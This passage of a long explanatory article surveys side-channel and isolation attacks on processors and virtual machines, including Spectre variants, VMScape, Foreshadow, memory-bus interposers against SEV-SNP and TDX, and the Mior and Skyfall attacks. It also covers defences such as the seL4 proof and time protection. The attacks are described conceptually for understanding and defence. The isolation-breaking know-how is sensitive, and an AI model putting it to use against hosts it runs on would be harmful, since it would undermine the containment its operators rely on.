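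A software update cannot change a memory chip's physical design, so vulnerable modules still in use in 2026 depend on measures such as faster refresh and error correction. These measures reduce speed for as long as operators keep the hardware.

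## Since 2018: leaks through speculative execution

In the cache attacks of the previous decade, an attacker in one virtual machine could learn about a secret only when a neighbouring machine used it. On 3 January 2018 researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that let an attacker choose which data the processor fetched. Both come from speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed. Nearly all fast processors work this way, so the flaws affected most computers in use.

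### How a processor guesses

Suppose a kernel keeps a table of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15, and returns whichever entry a program asks for. It must first check that the number is below the table's length. This check is a branch, a point where the next instruction depends on a result. If the length is in main memory, it may take 250 cycles to arrive, and the processor could run hundreds of instructions in that time. So it guesses:

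1. The branch predictor, which records how earlier branches turned out, supplies a guess. This check has nearly always passed, so the guess is that it will pass again.
2. The processor runs ahead. It reads the table entry and starts on the instructions that use it, but keeps the results provisional.
3. The length arrives, and the processor compares the guess with the real result.
4. If the guess was right, the processor makes the results permanent and has saved most of the wait.
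5. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results and goes back to take the other path.

Suppose a program asks for entry 1,000, which does not exist. The check will fail, but the processor may already have read whatever is at that position in the kernel's memory and used the value to decide what to load next. The processor discards the value in step 5 but leaves the loaded data in the cache. Which data is there depends on the value, so the program can infer the value by timing its reads.

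### What the instruction manual leaves out

A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does to registers and memory. In the example, the kernel refuses the request and every register and memory location ends up with the correct value, so the processor has done what the manual requires. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, describes the processor as erasing the "programmer-visible effects" of a wrong guess while its caches keep the changes. Caches and predictors belong to the microarchitecture, which is how a particular chip carries out its instructions, and the manual does not rule out traces of discarded work there.

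A hypervisor can therefore match the official specification exactly and still run on a chip that leaks data. Alpha's rule that unpredictable results must not depend on forbidden data would probably not have helped, because the results here are correct. A perfect simulation would have no such difference between the specification and the chip's behavior.

### Spectre

In a Spectre attack, a wrong prediction changes what the victim's own code does. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes a test in which one program read all the memory of another on the same computer, a simple program the researchers had written with a secret in its memory. The researchers also used ordinary JavaScript, the language of web pages, to get past a browser's sandbox.

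The table of 16 entries is an example of the first version of Spectre. The second, Spectre v2, exploits indirect branches, which take their destination from a register or from memory. The predictor guesses this destination, and programs that share a processor core may also share the predictor's records. An attacker's branches can then cause a wrong guess in a victim's program, which briefly runs a part of its own code that it should not have reached.

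*An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) points out that the victim must contain a suitable piece of code and that the attacker gets only data the victim may read. The second limit matters little when the victim is a kernel or a hypervisor, which can read almost everything. In January 2018 Google's researchers read a host kernel's memory from inside a KVM guest at about 1,500 bytes a second, though only with a particular version of that kernel.

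### Meltdown

Meltdown doesn't depend on the victim's code. In 2018 operating systems mapped the kernel's memory in every program's page table, marked as off-limits, because this made system calls faster. When a program tried to read such an address, most Intel processors fetched the data and let the next few instructions use it before blocking the access. The program then received an error, but those instructions had already changed the cache.

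Any program could therefore read the kernel's memory, even from inside a container. Older Xen guests, which ran a modified kernel, could read the hypervisor's memory, but guests that used Intel's virtualization extension could not. AMD's processors did not have the flaw.

Operating systems responded by giving each program a page table with almost none of the kernel in it, so the processor has to switch tables at each system call. Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, expected this to slow the company's servers by 0.1% to 6% before tuning. He expected a far larger slowdown for programs that make system calls constantly. Intel later corrected the flaw in the processor hardware.

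A similar fix does not stop Spectre. According to *EVAX* (2026), Spectre still works on a processor that prevents ordinary programs from reading kernel memory speculatively. Spectre makes the victim do the reading, which the victim has permission to do.

### Foreshadow and the data sampling flaws

Foreshadow, which became public in August 2018, was worse for virtual machines. Intel calls it L1 Terminal Fault, or L1TF. A page table entry can be marked as absent, which should stop the processor from using it. Intel's processors raised an error but meanwhile searched the L1 cache, the fastest cache in each core, for the address left in the entry. For a guest, they also skipped the hypervisor's stage of address translation, so the guest could read any data in its core's L1 cache, whether it belonged to the hypervisor or to another guest.

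Hypervisors began to empty this cache before running a guest. It holds only about 32 kilobytes, so refilling it takes little time. But with Hyper-Threading, another program on the same core can refill the cache while the guest is running. For full protection, operators had to turn Hyper-Threading off or prevent different customers' programs from sharing a core at the same time. In 2005, Percival had recommended running one program per core.

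In May 2019 several research groups disclosed the microarchitectural data sampling flaws, also in Intel processors. A core has small internal buffers that hold data on its way to and from memory. A read that was going to fail could briefly pick up whatever an earlier operation had left in them. The attacker could not choose which address to read and had to wait for useful data to pass through, but the leak crossed the boundaries between programs, between programs and the kernel, and between guests and the hypervisor.

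Intel issued a microcode update that made an existing instruction also clear the buffers, and kernels and hypervisors now run that instruction when they hand over the processor. Turning off Hyper-Threading again caused the largest slowdown. Apple measured a performance loss of up to 40% in some tests with full protection, which included turning the feature off.

AMD's processors did not have these Intel flaws, but they had similar ones. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) systematically tested processors for leakage across isolation boundaries and found four new leaks, including one between virtual machines on AMD's Zen 4. AMD repaired that leak. *SKYFALL* describes gaps in AMD's repairs for a related group of flaws, but the attacker must already have high privilege on the host.

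### VMScape

The clearest case of a guest reading its host's data through Spectre is VMScape, which Jean-Claude Graf, Sandro Rüegge, Ali Hajiabadi and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich published in September 2025. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* quotes them calling it the first complete Spectre attack in which a guest's user can read arbitrary data from the hypervisor on a host with unmodified software and default settings.

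After 2018, Intel and AMD changed their predictors to keep the records of kernels and ordinary programs apart. That separation is too simple for a computer with virtual machines, where the host and each guest have their own kernel and ordinary programs. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, existing hardware protection already covered the most obvious case of a guest controlling predictions in the host. But the researchers found that it did not cover every combination. On AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake, a program in a guest could still influence predictions for QEMU, the host program that imitates the guest's devices.

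A confined QEMU can still read its own memory, where the researchers found a key for encrypting the guest's disk. On Zen 4 they read this memory at 32 bytes a second, about two and a half times the rate that the Orange Book's guidelines treated as high. At that speed, an attacker who knows where a 256-bit key is stored can copy it in one second.

Most of the attack time therefore goes into finding the key. Reports of the total time differ, probably because they draw on different versions of the paper. SecurityWeek gives 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. SC Media gives less than 13 minutes, including 128 seconds to read the key. It also reports that 98.7% of the data was accurate and that the attack succeeded 43% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need 2.3 attempts on average. These would take roughly 30 to 42 minutes if failed attempts last as long as successful ones, which is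 well within a month's rental of a virtual machine.

A host can be at risk even if its copy of QEMU holds no keys. *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that an ordinary program inside a guest may be able to use the hypervisor to attack the guest's own kernel. QEMU can read the guest's memory, so a program that steers QEMU may reach data that the guest's kernel would not let it read.

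The same documentation lists more Intel processors as affected than the researchers attacked, including Alder Lake and later generations. Root (2025) writes in *Virtual-machine escape*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, that newer Intel designs make the current version of the attack impossible. Both statements can be true, because the Linux list covers processors on which the weakness might allow some attack.

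### The repair for VMScape

Since 2018, processors have had an instruction that flushes the predictor's records of indirect branches. Linux already used it to protect one process from another at a context switch, when the kernel stops running one process and starts another. But a guest and its copy of QEMU belong to the same process, so when the guest needs a device, QEMU can start running without a context switch or a flush.

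Linux now tracks whether a core has run a guest that might be malicious, and flushes the predictor before QEMU or another ordinary program next runs there. Exits that KVM handles without QEMU need no extra flush. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports an overhead of about 1% in typical use.

A simple calculation shows why the number of flushes matters. If each flush costs *t* seconds, including the time the predictor needs to relearn its guesses, and the host flushes *n* times a second, the share of processor time lost is

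*n* × *t*.

Suppose a flush takes five microseconds. A guest that needs QEMU 2,000 times a second loses 1% of its time. If the host flushed at every exit, with 40,000 exits a second, the guest would lose 20%. A guest that uses imitated devices heavily will lose more than the typical figure.

The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the major Linux distributions had patches by publication. Hosts that run two programs at once on each core may need a further setting to keep one program from influencing the processor's predictions for the other. The researchers tested only KVM with QEMU. For other hypervisors, including VMware's and Microsoft's, they wrote that they trusted the processor makers to have told the vendors.

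### Repairs and what got past them

VMScape belongs to a long series of findings about Spectre v2. Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU* traces most of the series, starting in 2018 with retpoline. Linux and other systems used retpoline to replace risky indirect branches in their own code with return instructions, whose predictions seemed easier to control.

| Year | Finding | Protection it got past | Response |
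|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Branch History Injection | Separate predictions for programs and the kernel | No loading of small programs into the kernel by ordinary users |
| 2022 | Retbleed | Retpoline | Extra protection for return instructions |
| 2023 | Inception | AMD's extra protection for returns | Safe RET, which prepares the predictor just before each return |
| 2024 | InSpectre Gadget | The limit on loading programs into the kernel | Clearing or isolating the branch history on entry to the kernel |
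| 2025 | Training Solo | Clearing the branch history | A new Intel instruction that acts as a barrier, and other changes |
| 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Intel's separation of programs and the kernel | Microcode update |
| 2025 | VMScape | Flushing between processes | Flushing before QEMU runs |

Some of these repairs slow processors down far more than the one for VMScape. The Retbleed paper reports a slowdown of 14% on AMD's processors and 39% on Intel's with the patches installed.

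*Training Solo*, by the VUSec research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, mattered most for virtual machines. Earlier repairs relied on the assumption that an attacker outside the kernel must plant the misleading predictions. *Training Solo* describes how the kernel's own branches can create misleading predictions for one another. The group read kernel memory on recent Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes a second, over 500 times VMScape's rate. They also found two hardware flaws that broke the separation completely and again allowed leaks from guest to guest and from guest to host.

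Arm's designs have also failed. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports attacks that avoid the step Arm's existing fixes block. A demonstration leaked kernel memory at 24,628 bits (about 3 kilobytes) a second. According to the paper, success depends heavily on how the victim's code is arranged.

### Interrupt injection

In August 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT published a weakness that many of the newer repairs share. These repairs clear or isolate the predictor's records before the kernel uses the predictor, and their designers had assumed that nothing harmful could happen in between. But an interrupt, for example from a timer, can arrive at almost any point, and the kernel's routine for handling it can leave new misleading records behind.

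With AMD's Safe RET, the interval is only two instructions long and usually lasts tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. The researchers still hit it. On a Zen 2 processor with current fixes, an ordinary program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password, after about 18 minutes. This leak crosses the boundary between a program and the kernel, but the researchers did not demonstrate it from a guest to its host.

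The three processor makers responded differently. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET. AMD's engineers had already written a Linux fix, which The Hacker News dates to 2 June. The fix makes the kernel treat an interrupted Safe RET sequence as complete, so that it does not use a spoiled prediction.

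Intel paid the researchers a bonus but decided no new fix was needed, because practical use "depends on many factors" and existing guidance covered the attack. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop the attack. Their full attack worked on AMD's processor, but on Intel's they showed only that they could cause wrong predictions in the kernel, which gives Intel's position some support. Arm said the method falls under "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against.

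### Branch Target Reuse and RISC-V

VUSec reported the next finding on 29 September 2026. It concerns just-in-time compilers, which write machine code while a program runs. Browsers use them for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel uses one for small programs that filter network traffic. When such a compiler no longer needs a piece of code, it may put new code in the same place. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that processors make sure they run the new code but may keep old predictions about where to jump. Those predictions can briefly send the processor to the wrong place in the new code.

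*New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists processors from all three makers as affected. VUSec built two complete attacks on the Linux kernel, and *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the researchers could obtain the administrator's scrambled password within minutes. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64508* describes a Linux fix that deals with this kind of reuse by flushing the predictor before the kernel puts a new program where an old one was.

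Spectre also affects the faster chips that use RISC-V, the open design that Miralis and Violet run on. RISC-V seemed for a time to avoid these problems, partly because many of its chips are too simple to speculate very far. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers from the German institute CISPA and KU Leuven found all the major versions of Spectre on processors from SiFive and T-Head. On one of them, they read the Linux kernel's memory at 338 bytes a second. Repairs written for other processors do not carry over directly, because RISC-V chips vary so much and software has no standard way to find out which weaknesses a chip has.

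### Why the repairs fall short

Processor makers publish little about how their predictors work, so the people who write repairs often depend on incomplete descriptions. MIT's tests found that one of Intel's built-in protections worked on one generation of processors and failed on another. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) reports that faulty microcode in two Intel designs kept some predictions that the flush instruction should have removed. Systematic testing also found an effect on AMD processors that an AMD white paper had ruled out. AMD decided not to repair it because the leaked information was not sensitive.

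Predictors were also designed for speed, and isolation came later. A predictor has to guess before the processor has fully examined the instruction, so it works from short summaries of addresses and past branches. Two unrelated branches can have the same summary. In ordinary use, the processor discards the occasional wrong guess and loses a little time. Fully recording which program each prediction belongs to would take space and might delay every guess. Intel's predictors also update their records slightly late, and Branch Privilege Injection exploited this delay to bypass the separation between programs and the kernel.

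A stronger repair, blocking interrupts during the vulnerable interval, would stop Trujillo and Yan's attack but would probably slow computers too much to be practical. Their alternative is to clean the predictor again when an interrupt ends. This looks workable on AMD's processors but could make the attack more reliable on Intel's, because the attack depends on the interrupt leaving a consistent state, which cleaning produces.

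Linux at one time rejected small programs meant to run in the kernel if they looked vulnerable to the first version of Spectre. *Mitigating Spectre-PHT using Speculation Barriers in Linux BPF* (2024) found that it rejected 24% to 54% of 844 programs from popular projects, depending on the settings. People who needed those programs had to turn the protection off.

*SpecIBT* (2026) also lists mistakes in the repairs themselves, unclear definitions of what an attacker can do, and "overly optimistic assumptions". VMScape and interrupt injection fit the last description well. Each repair worked in the situation its designers had considered, but researchers found another where it failed. A processor that never speculates would avoid these leaks, but it would be much slower and could still leak through ordinary use of its caches.

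### Whether attackers use these leaks

There is very little public evidence that criminals have used these attacks. OffSeq's *VMScape attack* reports no known use of VMScape, but it is a weak source because it is partly a machine-written summary. Root considers a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely and argues that home users have little to fear from Spectre in general, because someone who can already run malware on a computer has easier ways to steal from it.

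That argument is weaker for clouds, as Root accepts, because anyone can rent a virtual machine and run code beside other customers. Root also claims that researchers had shown no realistic attack before VMScape. This is debatable, though most earlier demonstrations did rely on conditions that favored the attacker. The same month, VUSec described using L1TF, a flaw disclosed seven years earlier, to read data from another virtual machine on Google's cloud, on older processors with the usual fixes.

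At least one working tool has circulated outside universities. In 2021 the researcher Julien Voisin found Spectre attack programs for Linux and Windows on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. They appeared to come from a commercial security testing kit made by Immunity, which also developed the Cloudburst escape. Their presence there does not show that anyone used them in a crime.

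A lack of reports is also weaker evidence that no attacks have happened for these leaks than for escapes. The attackers who exploited VMware's flaws left files behind, which Huntress found and dated. A program that reads secrets through the cache changes no files on the victim's machine, and any forbidden request it makes fails, so an ordinary log would probably show nothing unusual.

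## 2009 to 2026: proofs, partitioned hardware and encrypted virtual machines

Each repair for Spectre dealt with a known leak. Other work tries to rule out whole classes of failure in advance. Some researchers prove that a kernel or hypervisor is free of errors, and others divide the hardware so that one customer's activity cannot affect another's timing. Processor makers encrypt a guest's memory so that even the host cannot read it.

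### The seL4 proof

In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof about the code of its seL4 kernel, a step that Digital's engineers had left out for the VAX security kernel. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes it as the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the work that needs full privilege and leaves jobs such as driving devices to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. According to *seL4 whitepaper*, it also works as a hypervisor for guests such as Linux.

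The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each system call does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what people actually use. The team proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one rules out:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(executable specification) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification).

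The abstract specification covers every request a program can make, including malformed ones, so no request can crash the kernel or write past the end of a buffer. An error like VENOM's would have made the proof fail.

Most of the effort went into more than 150 invariants, facts that hold before and after every system call. One is that no two of the kernel's objects overlap in memory. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so some small changes take a lot of work to verify. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, 17% of the original proof effort.

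Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on an x86 version had found 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144, mostly typos and misread specifications, though many could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable. The earlier proof, about the two specifications, had led to some 500 changes, about half of them to correct design errors. These figures support proving both the design and the code, rather than choosing between them as the old dispute assumed.

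The whole proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on tools and methods. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives the size of the verified code as 7,500 lines. At 230 working days a year, 11 person-years comes to about three lines of verified code a day, no better than the estimate from the VAX kernel's time. The VAX kernel was more than six times as large. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs, so the same work would probably take far less human effort today.

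Making seL4 provable slowed it very little. It could pass a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-tuned assembly code in a similar kernel. In the 1970s, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found that simplifying a kernel enough to prove it correct made the kernel about ten times slower.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Their proof covered only computers with one processor. Murray and Sewell (2013) report that a later proof removed the assumption about the compiler by matching the compiled machine code to the C code.

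### Proving that information does not flow

A kernel that meets its specification can still leak secrets. Suppose the specification allows a system call to return any digit from 0 to 9. Code that always returns a digit of another program's password meets that specification. Refinement therefore preserves secrecy only if the specification leaves no such choices open.

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's C code. Their version is intransitive, which means that a policy can require information to pass through an intermediary. For example, a network administrator can allow data from the internet to reach office computers only through a malware filter.

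To make the theorem true, the team removed choices of this kind from the specification and changed the kernel itself. The new kernel gave each security domain, a group of programs under one policy, fixed turns on the processor, so that no domain could signal by finishing early. The proof also assumes that devices do not interrupt the processor, because the timing of an interrupt could carry information. Drivers have to check their devices regularly instead, which takes extra time.

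The slides from NICTA (2013) state plainly that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels".

### How a proof can hold while the chip leaks

A proof about a computer is a proof about a mathematical model of it. Suppose the model contains registers and memory but no cache. High, the party with secrets, either reads a large table or does nothing. Low, the observer, then reads one of its own numbers, which is 7.

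In the model, Low gets 7 in both cases, so its view doesn't depend on what High did, as noninterference requires. On the real chip, High's table may have pushed Low's number out of the cache, so Low gets 7 after 50 cycles in one case and after 250 in the other. Low learns the secret from this difference in delay, even though the theorem is correct about the number.

Because the delay depends on the cache, the model would need not only a clock but also the cache, the branch predictor and every other part that affects speed. Manufacturers publish little about these parts. Spectre is harder still to capture, because code after a failed check never runs in such a model.

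Security evaluators made the same assumption in the 1980s. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) criticises the Orange Book for assuming that nobody could compromise the hardware, and argues that software cannot be trustworthy if the hardware it runs on is untrustworthy. The seL4 proof is still useful because it rules out the kind of software error behind the escapes of 2026, at least in the code it covers.

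### Verified hypervisors

KVM and the Linux kernel around it are far too large to prove in this way. In 2021 researchers at Columbia University published SeKVM, a version of KVM split in two. A core of about 3,800 lines controls the memory of every guest, and the rest of KVM and Linux runs with less privilege. The researchers proved that the core keeps guests' memory secret and intact even if an attacker takes over everything else on the host. KVM/370 had a similar split, but no proof about its code.

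The SeKVM proof covers computers with several processors and took about two person-years. Most applications ran less than 10% slower than on ordinary KVM. SeKVM's unproved part still handles disks and networks, so guests have to encrypt the data they send to them. That part can also stop a guest from running. The proof does not cover leaks through timing.

Amazon brought the idea to a large commercial cloud. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine for servers with its Graviton5 processor. This small program enforces the separation between virtual machines, and Amazon has used formal proof to verify it. Customers still rely on the processor to behave as the proof assumes.

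All of these projects prove a small program. SeKVM's core, Miralis and seL4 each have fewer than 10,000 lines, far fewer than even Firecracker.

### Time protection

Qian Ge and colleagues, some of whom had worked on seL4, addressed the timing channels in *Time Protection* (2018), which they presented at a conference in 2019. They argued that an operating system should protect time as it protects memory. Unlike Digital's fuzzy time, which blurred the clocks that guests could read, time protection leaves the clocks accurate and tries to remove the timing differences they would measure.

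The kernel divides whatever hardware it can between customers. In many processors, a page's physical address determines which part of the last-level cache it can occupy, so the kernel can sort pages into groups, called colours, that never compete for the same part, and give each customer separate colours. It cannot divide the small caches and predictors inside a core, so it flushes them before another customer uses the core. Each customer also gets a separate copy of the kernel's code, because using a shared copy would leave traces in the cache.

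Flushing the cache can itself leak information. Suppose customers A and B take turns on a core for 10 milliseconds each. The kernel has to write changed data back to memory before it can empty the cache, so a flush takes 5 microseconds if A has changed little and 25 if A has changed a lot. If B starts as soon as the flush ends, B can tell from the delay how much data A changed. The kernel therefore makes every switch last 40 microseconds, however long the flush takes.

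If each turn lasts *T* and each switch takes *P*, the share of time lost is

*P* / (*T* + *P*).

In the example, this is 40 / 10,040, or about 0.4%. With 1-millisecond turns, it would be 3.8%. Customers lose more in practice, because each turn begins with empty caches and each customer has only part of the last-level cache. The division of memory is also rigid, since a customer with half the colours can use only half the memory.

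Ge and colleagues built time protection into seL4 and measured an average slowdown of a few per cent on standard programs. But processors offered no reliable way to clear everything inside a core, and some information still leaked on an Intel chip.

In 2021 researchers from ETH Zurich, the University of New South Wales and other institutions tried the same idea on an open RISC-V processor that they could modify. Software alone could not clear the core properly. One new flush instruction closed all five channels they tested, and a later version slowed programs by about 2%. This suggests that the main obstacle is what manufacturers choose to build, not the slowdown.

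In 2023 Australian researchers proved in a model that time protection closes timing channels if the kernel divides or flushes every piece of hardware that can affect timing. The proof doesn't require knowing how long any operation takes, which avoids much of the problem of secret hardware designs. But it does require a complete list of the hardware that affects timing and a flush that works. Neither is safe to assume, given the faulty flushes on some Intel processors.

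Two customers' programs on different cores can still signal each other through the memory bus, as programs on Digital's VAX did. Ordinary processors cannot strictly divide the bus. To stop deliberate signalling, the kernel would have to run only one customer's programs at a time on the whole machine. The kernel also cannot divide or flush everything that two programs share under Hyper-Threading.

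### A core or a machine for each customer

A cloud provider can avoid much of this work by giving each customer separate cores, as Amazon does for most of its virtual machines. Neighbours then never use the same core's caches or predictors. Since 2021 Linux has also had core scheduling, which lets Hyper-Threading stay on but allows only programs in the same trusted group to share a core at the same time. The last-level cache and the memory remain shared.

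Giving each customer a separate machine also closes those channels and prevents Rowhammer attacks between customers. The main objection is price. Suppose a 64-core server costs $6.40 an hour and a customer needs four cores. A four-core share of the server would cost 40 cents an hour, so renting the whole machine costs 16 times as much. A bank may think this is cheap, but it would be unworkable for a service that starts a new sandbox for every visitor to a website.

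Customers who rent a whole machine still share it with earlier and later customers. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a small change to the firmware of its management chip, and returned it. Eclypsium later rented the same server and found the change still there. IBM responded by reinstalling this firmware before each new rental.

### Encryption against the host

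Proofs and separate hardware protect customers from one another, but the owner of the host can normally read everything in a guest. Processor makers address this with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain.

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. SGX protects part of a single program, called an enclave, so developers usually have to divide their software to use it. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. AMD first encrypted memory and then, from 2017, the contents of the processor's registers. SEV-SNP added protection against a hypervisor that restores old data or rearranges the guest's memory.

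In TDX, Intel software called the TDX module keeps the tables that determine which memory each protected guest can reach, and the hypervisor must call the module to change them. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor keep its own tables, but the processor checks them against another table, the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every page.

The customer also needs to know that the protection is on and that the right software is running. When a protected guest starts, the processor records a measurement, a short number calculated from the guest's initial software. It then signs an attestation report containing the measurement. The customer checks the report before sending any secrets.

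Encrypting a virtual machine removes the hypervisor and the host's kernel from the customer's trusted computing base and makes the customer rely more on the processor and its firmware. The host can still refuse to run the guest. The slowdown is usually small for calculation but larger for heavy use of disks and networks, because the guest has to copy that data through memory the host can read.

### Attacks on the memory bus

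The processor encrypts data before sending it along the wires to the memory chips. Early versions of SGX also kept counters that revealed whether someone had replaced the data with an older copy. The counters were practical only for a small amount of memory, so Intel left them out when it adapted SGX for large servers. TDX and SEV-SNP also lack them. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare such memory to a locked notebook with undated pages, where an old page still reads perfectly well.

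In 2025 several groups attacked this kind of encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM, from researchers in Belgium and Britain, used about $50 of parts to redirect memory accesses on servers with DDR4 memory. The attack gave access to data in SGX enclaves and defeated SEV-SNP's attestation.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded the encrypted data passing between the processor and memory. The processor produces the same encrypted result whenever it writes the same value to the same address. If a location in memory can hold only "yes" or "no", and these appear on the wires as 58 and 91, an attacker who has once worked out which is which can read the answer from then on without the key. By matching a larger set of encrypted values to their originals, the researchers recovered a key that SGX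 uses for attestation. Someone with such a key can sign a false report for software that runs without protection.

In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory, and to TDX and SEV-SNP, with less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel confirmed in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the attack affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but stated that it "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about such physical attacks. AMD also said that SEV-SNP was not meant to stop physical attacks, and planned no fix.

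DDRop, a device built from $159 worth of parts, followed in September 2026. It works at the memory's full speed and makes the memory silently discard chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data. On TDX, the researchers used it to switch a victim's guest into debugging mode, which lets the hypervisor read the guest's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They also forged an attestation report for a guest of their own. TDX has a stronger integrity setting that would block the debugging attack but not the forgery.

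De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "*even from the cloud provider*", whose staff can reach the machines. DDRop needs one brief visit to install the board, and the rest is done in software. A technician could make that visit, a supplier could tamper with the server before delivery, or a government could demand access. The manufacturers did state the exclusion openly. The protection keeps most of its value against someone who breaks into the hypervisor remotely, but it gives a customer who distrusts the provider much less than the name "confidential computing" suggests.

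### Mior and the start-up of SEV-SNP

That exclusion does not apply to Mior, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026. Mior needs no added circuit board, but the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and the server must contain a device such as a graphics card. AMD classes both the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted in its description of SEV-SNP.

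The Reverse Map Table protects itself as well as the guests, but a security co-processor on the chip first has to fill it in when the machine starts. According to *Mior* (2026), the attack changes the routing inside the processor so that the co-processor's writes go to the attacker's device instead of main memory. The device returns the expected values, so the co-processor's checks succeed and start-up appears normal, but part of the real table remains unset.

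The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers could then read and change a protected guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious guest produce the attestation report of a harmless one. An optional feature that hides even the encrypted data from the hypervisor did not stop the attacks. The researchers tested only one Zen 5 processor, but think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. Ordinary virtual machines face no new risk because they already trust the host.

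The same weakness had appeared before. *RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, found that overwriting eight bytes of the table during start-up compromised all of it. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) had already misled the co-processor by changing the chip's internal routing. *BREAKFAST* (2026) described a second attack of this type and argued that the weaknesses were systemic. Mior supports that argument because it is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked did not stop. AMD has issued firmware for Mior, dated 12 August, and planned to send server makers a further necessary update in December.

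*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) had already found several attacks on other parts of the design by formally modelling the system's software interface and checking nearly a hundred properties. That work can show whether a hypervisor could misuse the permitted commands, but finding Mior would require a different model that includes the routing between parts of the chip.

### Skyfall and flaws in TDX

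Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, leaks data without changing the table. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a protected guest fail to start, the processor has already loaded some of the guest's saved state into its cache and does not clear it properly. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor looks up cached data by a short summary of its address, and that two addresses can have the same summary, which lets privileged software briefly access data it should not see.

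The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test guest that they had modified to pause while the key was in its registers. They point out that a hypervisor can get a similar result by running an unmodified guest one step at a time. The attack matters because SEV-SNP is designed to protect guests from the hypervisor. On an ordinary host, an attack that needs a hypervisor's privileges would matter little. AMD released new microcode and planned further firmware for November.

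Intel's newer design has also had flaws that did not require physical access. In August, Intel (2026) disclosed that some Xeon 6 processors mishandled overlapping ranges of protected memory, and issued a microcode update. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD had disclosed more than 200 flaws, including critical ones in TDX software.

### The end of SGX

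On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that its coming Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to support SGX. It will concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. This has a security drawback, because an enclave can contain a few thousand lines of carefully checked code, while a TDX guest usually brings a whole operating system, and an error anywhere in its kernel can expose the customer's data. Most customers would still rather move an existing virtual machine than rewrite their programs to fit an enclave. Intel plans to support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, so some customers will depend on SGX for years, although researchers have already defeated its memory encryption.

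## What could be learned or reached from inside a perfect simulation

Confidential computing is meant to stop a host from reading its guests. In a perfect simulation the host could read everything, but nothing inside could detect what kind of machine it was running on. Philosophers came to this subject by asking whether people could tell if their own world were a simulation.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

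In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is very probably true. Almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can simulate people in detail, almost all that could do so choose not to, or most beings with experiences like ours are in simulations. The philosopher David Chalmers goes through the arithmetic in *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If a share *p* of civilizations reach the advanced stage, and each of those runs *N* simulations on average, the share of such beings who are in simulations is

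*pN* / (*pN* + 1).

This assumes that each simulation contains as many people as an original civilization. If one civilization in 100 gets that far and runs 1,000 simulations, *pN* is 10, and ten of every eleven people are in simulations.

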